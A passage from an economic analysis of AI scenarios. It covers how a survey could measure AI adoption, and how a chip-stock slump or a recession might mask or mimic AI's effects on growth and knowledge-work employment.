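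It will take longer to tell the modest scenario from the substantial one. The best evidence would come from a repeated survey of how often workers did each task in the past week, how often they used AI for it and how often AI did it alone. Such a survey would measure adoption and the automation share directly.

### How a downturn could hide the signs

Anthropic's economists told Axios that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals. One such shock may already have begun. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

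When share prices fall, people who own shares spend less. Jason Furman's estimates imply that rising AI share prices had added about 0.3 percent to GDP. If that effect reversed during 2027, it would cancel the 0.2 points that AI adds to growth that year in the modest scenario and make the substantial scenario harder to recognize.

Lower share prices could also change the economy's path by making it harder for AI companies to raise money. If that happened, they would build fewer data centers, computing power would stay expensive and firms would adopt AI more slowly. Weak growth would then be a sign that the economy really was moving toward the modest scenario.

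A recession would cause the opposite confusion in the labor market. Even if AI had nothing to do with it, firms would stop hiring knowledge workers and unemployment would rise, as in the extreme scenario, and some companies would probably blame AI.

Comparing knowledge work with other occupations would help distinguish the effects of AI from those of a recession. Recessions usually hit construction and manufacturing hard, whereas in the model AI raises pay and employment outside knowledge work. If hiring fell for accountants and programmers but rose for electricians and nursing assistants, and output per worker grew quickly, AI would be the likelier cause. If hiring fell everywhere and output fell with it, an ordinary recession would be more likely. In that case, it might not be clear which path AI was on until the economy had recovered.
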